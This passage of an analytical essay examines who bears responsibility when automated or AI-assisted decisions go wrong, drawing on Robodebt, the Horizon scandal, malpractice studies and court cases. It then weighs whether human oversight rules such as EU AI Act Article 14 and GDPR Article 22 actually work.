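Australia's Robodebt scheme is one of the best-documented cases of a government using a computer to move responsibility onto citizens. It began as a 2015 budget measure to recover supposed welfare overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for a longer period. According to Information Age, the government divided a year's income by 26 to estimate fortnightly earnings. If the result differed from what the person had reported, the computer raised a debt.

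Suppose a student earns nothing from July to December and claims a benefit. From January to June she stops claiming and earns A$1,500 a fortnight, or A$19,500 in total. The rule spreads that total evenly over the year, at A$750 a fortnight, so she appears to have been overpaid in the 13 fortnights when she truthfully reported no income. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness to the later inquiry, explained in The Conversation that the method in effect assumed steady earnings all year, which is unlikely for students and people without regular full-time hours.

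In practice, the scheme also moved the burden of proof to recipients, although the law required the government to have evidence that a debt existed. Previously, officials often got payslips from employers when the figures did not match. Under Robodebt, the department wrote to recipients and told them to confirm or correct the income themselves, which could mean finding payslips from years earlier. If someone did not reply, perhaps because the letter had gone to an old address, the computer used the average. One recipient, Felicity de Somerville, told reporters that the government took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning (Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026)).

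The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people. Counts of those affected vary, and Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices.

Critics had identified the fault by the end of 2016, but the government kept using averaging as its only evidence until November 2019. Tribunal members had been cancelling individual debts since 2017 because averaging did not prove them. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish these decisions, so one recipient's win did not help others whose debts had the same fault.

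The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the scheme's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. In the preface to the report, reprinted in The Mandarin's *Read Catherine Holmes’ robodebt royal commission final report*, Commissioner Holmes described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. She also named four oversight bodies, including the Ombudsman and the tribunal, that had done nothing effective to stop it.

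Different people were held to account in different ways. The Royal Commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected that finding. As prime minister in 2020, he had apologised for the distress without admitting legal liability (TRT World's *Australia to probe scheme that ripped $1.2B from welfare recipients*). In 2024 the head of the public service commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct, but could not penalise those who had already left.

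The Royal Commission also referred six people to Australia's anti-corruption body. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell misled officials of another department as they prepared the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and Serena Wilson misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigators thought that colleagues might have persuaded Withnell that the scheme needed no new law, and that circumstances might make him less morally culpable, but they still judged his conduct corrupt. They cleared the other four, including Morrison.

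Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face charges, because the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that there was too little admissible evidence, partly because key admissions made during its investigation cannot be used in a criminal trial. This protection makes it easier to require people to explain themselves, but harder to punish them for what they reveal.

Taxpayers paid for Robodebt. It was part of a package meant to save A$1.5 billion over five years, but it cost government agencies A$971 million, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. The government also refunded payments, cancelled debts and paid A$112 million in compensation, with 54 percent of recipients getting less than A$300 each. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

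Nissenbaum's barriers describe Robodebt much better than Matthias's argument does. Many people were involved in the scheme, and automation let them send out accusations that no official had examined. Matthias's argument does not apply because the averaging rule did not learn, a clerk could have worked out its results in advance by hand, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that it did not comply with the law.

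The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, two of which dealt directly with automated decisions. It recommended that agencies explain such decisions in plain language, provide a clear way to challenge them, and let independent experts see the rules and algorithms, and that the government consider giving some body the power to audit them. In October 2026 the Ombudsman criticised an algorithm that sets the level of home-care funding for older Australians. UA.News' *Омбудсман Австралії назвав алгоритм оцінки догляду за літніми несправедливим*, citing the Guardian, reports that he found no meaningful public explanation of how the tool reached its results and that the responsible department had not carried out the Robodebt recommendations on transparency. Assessors could not change a result even when they thought it was clinically wrong.

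### The Post Office and Horizon

In Britain, a faulty accounting system called Horizon led to criminal convictions. The Post Office began installing the system, built by the company now called Fujitsu, in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches. If Horizon showed more cash than a subpostmaster counted, the Post Office generally treated the difference as the subpostmaster's debt. Many paid from their savings. Around 1,000 were wrongly prosecuted, according to *Post Office scandal*, by Lloyd of the Press Association, and some went to prison.

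The law made it hard for accused subpostmasters to defend themselves. Prosecutors in England and Wales once had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, after the Law Commission advised that it was impractical. Courts then presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. But the evidence was in error logs held by Fujitsu and the Post Office. For years the Post Office also wrongly denied that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely.

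A presumption of reliability can mislead a court even when a system usually works. Suppose there are 10,000 branches, and in one year 20 subpostmasters steal enough to leave a large shortfall. If the software falsely shows a large shortfall at 0.3 percent of branches, about 30 innocent people will come under suspicion along with the 20 thieves. Three in five of the suspects would then be innocent, even though the software is correct for 99.7 percent of branches. A court needs to know how likely an error is among the branches that show shortfalls, which can be far higher than the error rate across all branches.

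In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon's faults could cause false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions at once. In the first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, the chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, found that Post Office bosses should have known the system was faulty, and that there was a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves as a result of the scandal (The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*).

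Even with an inquiry, establishing individual blame has been slow. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reported that the rest of the report could not appear before September 2026, and that police were waiting for it before recommending charges. In a Post Office statement (2025), its chairman, Nigel Railton, apologised and said that "lots of people made choices over two decades". His description is accurate, and it illustrates Nissenbaum's problem of many hands.

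Compensation has moved faster, though many victims waited decades for it. By 30 September 2026, claimants had received about £1,731 million, and 87 percent of Horizon claims had been settled (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*). The public has paid for this, though Fujitsu's European head told members of Parliament in January 2024 that the company had a moral obligation to contribute.

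In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption that computers work correctly. It suggested exempting routine material such as text messages and breathalyser readings, since a full technical inquiry into each would slow ordinary trials. The old rule might not have saved the subpostmasters, because prosecution witnesses were willing to testify that Horizon worked. A duty to disclose Horizon's known faults and error logs would probably have helped them more.

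### What mock jurors think of doctors who use AI

Few malpractice cases about AI advice have reached a jury, so researchers have asked the public to judge invented ones. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave 2,000 US adults a story about a doctor choosing a drug dose with advice from AI (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). The patient was harmed in every version. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor's decision more favourably if she accepted the advice than if she rejected it. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not improve their judgement of her decision in the same way.

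In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 US adults to read about a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or lung cancer, and to decide whether he had met his duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
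| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how rarely it misses | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it, but the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and jurors learned how often it gives false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist looked clearly worse to jurors when he disagreed with a correct AI than when he had no AI. An AI that made the same mistake did not clearly help him unless jurors were also told its error rates, and the effects of telling them were clear only in the brain bleed case.

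If real juries think the same way, a radiologist is safest acting on every alert, including those she believes are false. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans and only 10 show a real bleed. A radiologist who dismisses all 100 alerts is right 90 times, but only patients among the other 10 can sue her, so a jury never sees the cases where she was right to disagree. Stedtler and Leventi also note that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was. Fear of liability could therefore replace some missed diagnoses with another kind of error, unnecessary scans and treatment. Telling jurors the false-alarm rate reduces this pressure, at least in some cases.

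Participants in the experiments read short summaries alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. Most malpractice claims also end without a trial. The results may still affect what doctors do, because lawyers and insurers advise them on what a jury might think.

### Courts and new laws

Courts have been reluctant to excuse organisations that blame their software. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. A California law in force since January 2026 prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously,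 though they can still dispute whether they were at fault.

These rulings and laws address scapegoating, but someone still has to divide responsibility among those involved. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found a Tesla driver 67 percent responsible for a fatal 2019 crash and Tesla 33 percent. The driver was using the company's Autopilot system and had reached for a dropped phone when the car ran through a junction and killed a young woman standing beside a parked vehicle. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which Tesla contested. The jury avoided both extremes in the philosophical debate by blaming the driver for looking away and the company for designing and promoting a system that made looking away tempting.

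The maker of a tool may also share liability for the decisions its customers make. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday for discrimination, alleging that more than 100 employers had rejected him through its software. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. She did not decide whether the software discriminated.

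The European Union has replaced its rules on defective products with a directive that expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that a defect in the product caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or its causal role if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be sound. This is close to what Nissenbaum wanted, and it reverses the position of the subpostmasters, who had to disprove the computer's records without access to its logs.

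The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. A patient injured by a faulty dosing program could use it, but a job applicant wrongly rejected by software could not, and neither could someone in the position of the Robodebt recipients who lost only money. The European Commission proposed a separate law to help people prove fault in claims about AI, which could have covered some of these cases, but withdrew it in 2025. People whom the directive does not cover must rely on national law, on rules about discrimination or data protection, or on an appeal against the decision itself.

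## Whether adding a human reviewer repairs the problem

Lawmakers usually respond to the faults of decision aids by requiring human oversight, where a person must monitor the tool, approve its output or be able to overrule it. The reviewer is a second fix, meant to correct the first, and she can add new errors. Suppose a tool decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer catches 15 of those errors but also overturns 19 of the 950 correct decisions, or 2 percent. There are now 54 wrong decisions, and the displacement ratio of the review is 19/15, or about 1.3. If she still caught 15 errors, she would have to overturn fewer than 15 correct decisions, or about 1.6 percent, for the review to reduce the number of wrong decisions.

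### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer is most useful when she knows something the tool does not take into account. An official may learn from a phone call, for example, that an employer reported someone else's wages under a claimant's name. A reviewer who has only the tool's data is repeating its calculation, probably less accurately.

The reviewer also needs time. An official who must approve 60 decisions in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, which is not enough if a file takes 20 minutes to read. She needs the skill to recognise a bad answer, which she may lose once the tool does the routine work. And she needs the authority to change the result, which Australia's home-care assessors lacked.

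The reviewer must also be able to disagree without too much effort. If she can accept a recommendation with one click but has to write a page and find a supervisor to reject it, she will accept more bad ones. But the extra work may also stop her from rejecting good ones, so removing it is not always an improvement.

A human reviewer can approve every step without protecting anyone. In an opinion piece for C4ISRNET, Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the US Digital Service, gives the example of the Therac-25 radiation machine. Its operators dismissed cryptic error messages by pressing P to proceed, sometimes dozens or hundreds of times a day. One operator restarted the machine several times during a real malfunction and unknowingly gave repeated overdoses. The operators could have refused to continue, but they couldn't tell from the messages whether a fault was dangerous or trivial.

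### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green argues that people cannot do what any of these rules expects of them.

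An agency can easily satisfy a rule against solely automated decisions by having someone approve everything the machine produces. Many such rules also let people ask for a human to review their case. But people have to ask for this themselves, after the decision has harmed them, and many don't know they can.

Giving reviewers discretion to overrule a tool does not reliably help, because people are poor at judging when it is wrong. London police officers who checked the matches of a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule algorithms, but frequently to jail people the algorithm would release. Several studies also found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

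Guidance on "meaningful" oversight usually calls for reviewers who can disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. Green replies that most officials in high-stakes settings can already disagree, and that explanations often make people trust wrong advice more. Weighing all the information is also hard. In experiments with simulated cases, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk than to other considerations.

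His second charge is that oversight rules make flawed tools look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS at sentencing. COMPAS is a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court knew of doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this circular, since the score is useless if it may not change any sentence and needs to be reliable if it does.

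Oversight rules also give leaders someone to blame, what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." After Detroit police arrested a Black man based on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a "sloppy" investigation, and the companies behind the system blamed its users. Yet according to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they had not chosen to buy the system.

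Green's evidence against reviewers is broad, but some of it shows less than he claims. A judge's override counts as a mistake only if the algorithm was designed for the right goal, and some of Virginia's judges overrode scores because they thought young offenders were less culpable. Green also accepts that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate even when they are bad at judging which advice to reject, so a poor reviewer may still decide better with the tool than without it. The charge about legitimacy rests on examples, and nobody has measured how often a government would have dropped a tool if it couldn't promise human oversight. The Loomis ruling is still good evidence for that charge, because the court made judges' discretion a condition of using the score.

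### Institutional oversight

Green wants the main check to take place when an agency decides whether to adopt a tool, rather than at each individual decision. The agency would first have to justify the tool in writing. He would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate the technology became. For other uses, the agency would consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. If the decision follows clear rules and the tool has passed rigorous tests, the agency can rely mostly on the tool. If the decision needs discretion and the tool is unreliable, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should also decide alone unless experiments show that the tool improves their decisions.

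The agency would run those experiments before it adopted the tool, first with laypeople, who are cheap to recruit, and then with the officials who would use it. It would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get council approval before using surveillance technology. Unlike the Canadian and European impact assessments, his scheme would prevent an agency from approving its own system.

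One objection is that the scheme requires evidence about the tool but not about the officials it would assist. If officials wrongly refuse 10 percent of claims and a tool would cut this to 6 percent, each year of testing and debate leaves more people without their benefits. Green answers that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform itself in other ways. That is true, but agencies usually don't have to provide such evidence for those reforms either.

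Elected bodies can also approve bad systems. Cabinet approved Robodebt, whose promised savings appealed to ministers. A public hearing on the written averaging rule might have stopped it, since anyone with an irregular income could have seen the flaw. A hearing would be less likely to expose a subtle fault in a model, so the experiments matter more than the vote.

Testing a tool before adoption also cannot show how officials will use it years later. Kentucky's judges followed the risk scores at first and then returned to their old habits. Green therefore asks agencies to keep monitoring how staff use a tool. But monitoring is expensive, and an agency has little reason to look for problems in a system it fought to get approved.

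### Whether reviewers notice errors and discrimination

The best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where a tool scores reports of child neglect and abuse to help staff decide which families to investigate. A technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although some overrides required a supervisor's approval. The staff met most of the conditions for useful review. They knew what the caller had alleged, which the score did not include, and had made such decisions before the tool was introduced.

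Reviewers seem much worse at noticing discrimination. In a 2025 study, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. The participants were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. In interviews afterwards, they said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

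Even a reviewer who cares about fairness may see nothing wrong, because discrimination is a pattern across many cases. Suppose a tool recommends 60 percent of men and 45 percent of equally qualified women. A manager who reads 20 files might see six of ten men and five of ten women recommended, which looks normal. An analyst with 2,000 files, split evenly between men and women, would see about 600 men and 450 women recommended, a gap far too large to be chance. A company that wants to prevent discrimination therefore needs someone to examine the totals, even if a person reviews each case.

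### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and many public decisions. Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's text as amended to July 2026, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret and overrule the system's output, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use a system to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

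These duties cover skill and authority well, but they cover time and freedom from penalties much less clearly. Awareness is also a weak safeguard, because the training that Skitka and colleagues tested did not reduce errors of omission.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each wrongly confirms 40 percent of false matches, and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 16 percent. But both are comparing the same two similar faces, so their errors will often coincide and the true figure will be higher. The law allows an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the settings where a false match can do most harm, if national or EU law considers the double check disproportionate.

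The Act does not say how to prove that oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether reviewers reduce risk. Only an experiment can show whether reviewers press a stop button at the right time, because a checklist confirms only that the button exists. A checklist would also make it easy to carry out risk management as an end in itself, which Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations often do.

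None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer by amending the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. Standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

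The new dates are fixed regardless of the remaining standards, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A high-risk system already in use by then will generally be exempt from the duties unless its maker significantly changes the design, though separate rules cover systems meant for public authorities. A company could therefore have a reason to release a system early and avoid significant design changes, even ones that would make the system easier to oversee.

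### When a score is already the decision

An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects (Article 22). The word "solely" raises the problem Green identified, because a company can add a human reviewer and say that the reviewer makes the decision.

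The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered such an arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* in December 2023. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. SCHUFA supplied scores to banks, which decided whether to lend. But a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to the judgment, quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise an applicant could have been left without an explanation, because SCHUFA did not make the lending decision and the bank could not explain how the score was calculated.

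The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if people don't invoke it, according to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* by the law firm Bristows. But the ruling did not ban credit scores. The case went back to a court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether German law permits them, as Michalsons explains.

Measuring how much the score influences the result is better than asking whether a person was present. But frequent agreement with the score doesn't show whether the reviewer is careful. Suppose a score is right for 980 of 1,000 applicants. A perfect reviewer would disagree with it 20 times, and a careless one might also disagree 20 times, but about the wrong people. Green notes that under some official guidance, too much agreement counts as evidence that a decision is really automated. A bank could respond by telling staff to override more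 scores, which would make its decisions look more human but probably make them worse.

The European Commission's draft guidance on the AI Act treats influence similarly. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that hiring software may count as high-risk even if a manager formally makes the final choice. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced in October that member states had agreed a position on amending the GDPR itself. Talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members have agreed their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

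### When reviewers cannot keep up

Software companies have relied on human review for years, so they can show early what happens to it when AI multiplies the work. A developer submits a code change as a "pull request", which a colleague normally reads before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI.

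The company reached its goal after ten months. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Other things changed at the company too, and the researchers' main estimate is that AI use raised output by a factor of about 1.5. The typical change grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers do not seem to have met the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

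Total volume grew faster than output per developer, reaching 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The amount of code added without human review grew more than the percentages suggest, because the total number of changes also rose. For every 100 changes in the earlier period, there would be 310 in the same period of 2026, and the number without human review would rise ninefold, from about 11 to about 99.

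Quality did not obviously suffer. The share of changes that undid earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that their measures miss many defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. Even at a steady error rate, more changes mean more errors. The researchers estimate that developers each undid about 1.4 times as many changes as before.

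Perhaps many of the lost reviews would not have caught much, since reviewers approved about half of all changes without comment even before AI wrote most of the code. The AI reviewers may also have found some of the faults that people would have, though if they resemble the models that wrote the code, they may overlook the mistakes those models make. But review also teaches colleagues how the code works. If fewer people read it, the company may not notice that this knowledge is missing until something breaks and nobody knows how to fix it.

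Surveys suggest that reviewers outside this company are under pressure too. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers reported pressure to review faster and said the size and number of AI-assisted changes strained their attention and led to shallow or missed reviews. Most respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reported more submissions, including low-effort ones from newcomers. A contributor can now produce a change in minutes that takes someone else an hour to check, so part of the work has moved from the author to the reviewer.

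### Designs that use reviewers better

He and his colleagues advise companies to set targets for how thoroughly changes are reviewed, as well as for output, and to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. Any organisation with more decisions than its reviewers can read closely faces the same choice. Suppose a tool makes 10,000 decisions, of which 200 are wrong, and reviewers have 500 hours. They can spend three minutes on every decision or 30 minutes on each of 1,000. Assume that a three-minute check catches 10 percent of errors and a 30-minute check catches 70 percent.

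| What reviewers check | Errors in the cases they check | Errors they catch |
|---|---|---|
| Every decision, for 3 minutes | 200 | 20 |
| 1,000 random decisions, for 30 minutes | 20 | 14 |
| The 1,000 most doubtful decisions, for 30 minutes | 120 | 84 |
| The 900 most doubtful and 100 random others, for 30 minutes | 109 | 76 |

Selecting doubtful cases works best here because the example assumes that they contain 60 percent of the errors. If the tool were as confident when wrong as when right, selection would do no better than picking cases at random. The Swedish breast-screening trial successfully used a version of this design, in which only the riskiest tenth of mammograms went to a second reader. But at least one reader examined every woman's mammogram, so the trial does not show that an organisation can safely leave low-risk cases unread.

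Random checks catch few errors, but they let the organisation estimate how many there are. If auditors thoroughly check 300 random decisions and find no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1 percent, since a rate of 1 percent would produce at least one mistake in a sample that size about 95 percent of the time. Random checks can also reveal kinds of error that the tool never marks as doubtful. In the last row of the table, the organisation corrects eight fewer errors in order to keep this check on how it selects decisions for review.

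Planted errors test the reviewers instead of the tool. Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener whether she spotted them. This also helps by making weapons appear more often, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. An agency could plant wrong decisions among the files its officials approve, and remove them before they reached a claimant. But if officials learn to recognise the planted errors, a high score will be poor evidence that they catch real ones.

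A right of appeal brings in the person who knows most about the case and has the strongest reason to correct an error. A student accused of hiding income knows when she worked, and if she appeals, no reviewer has to guess which file to check. But suppose 1,000 people wrongly lose a benefit, 100 of them appeal and 80 win. The other 920 still go without the benefit, and they may include those least able to fill in the forms. Appeals also do little for someone who never learns of the error, such as a patient with a missed cancer.

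An agency can make appeals more useful by treating each successful one as a sign of a possible fault in the tool. If Australia had been required to publish the tribunal's Robodebt rulings and reopen every debt with the same flaw, a few determined claimants could have protected hundreds of thousands of people who never appealed.
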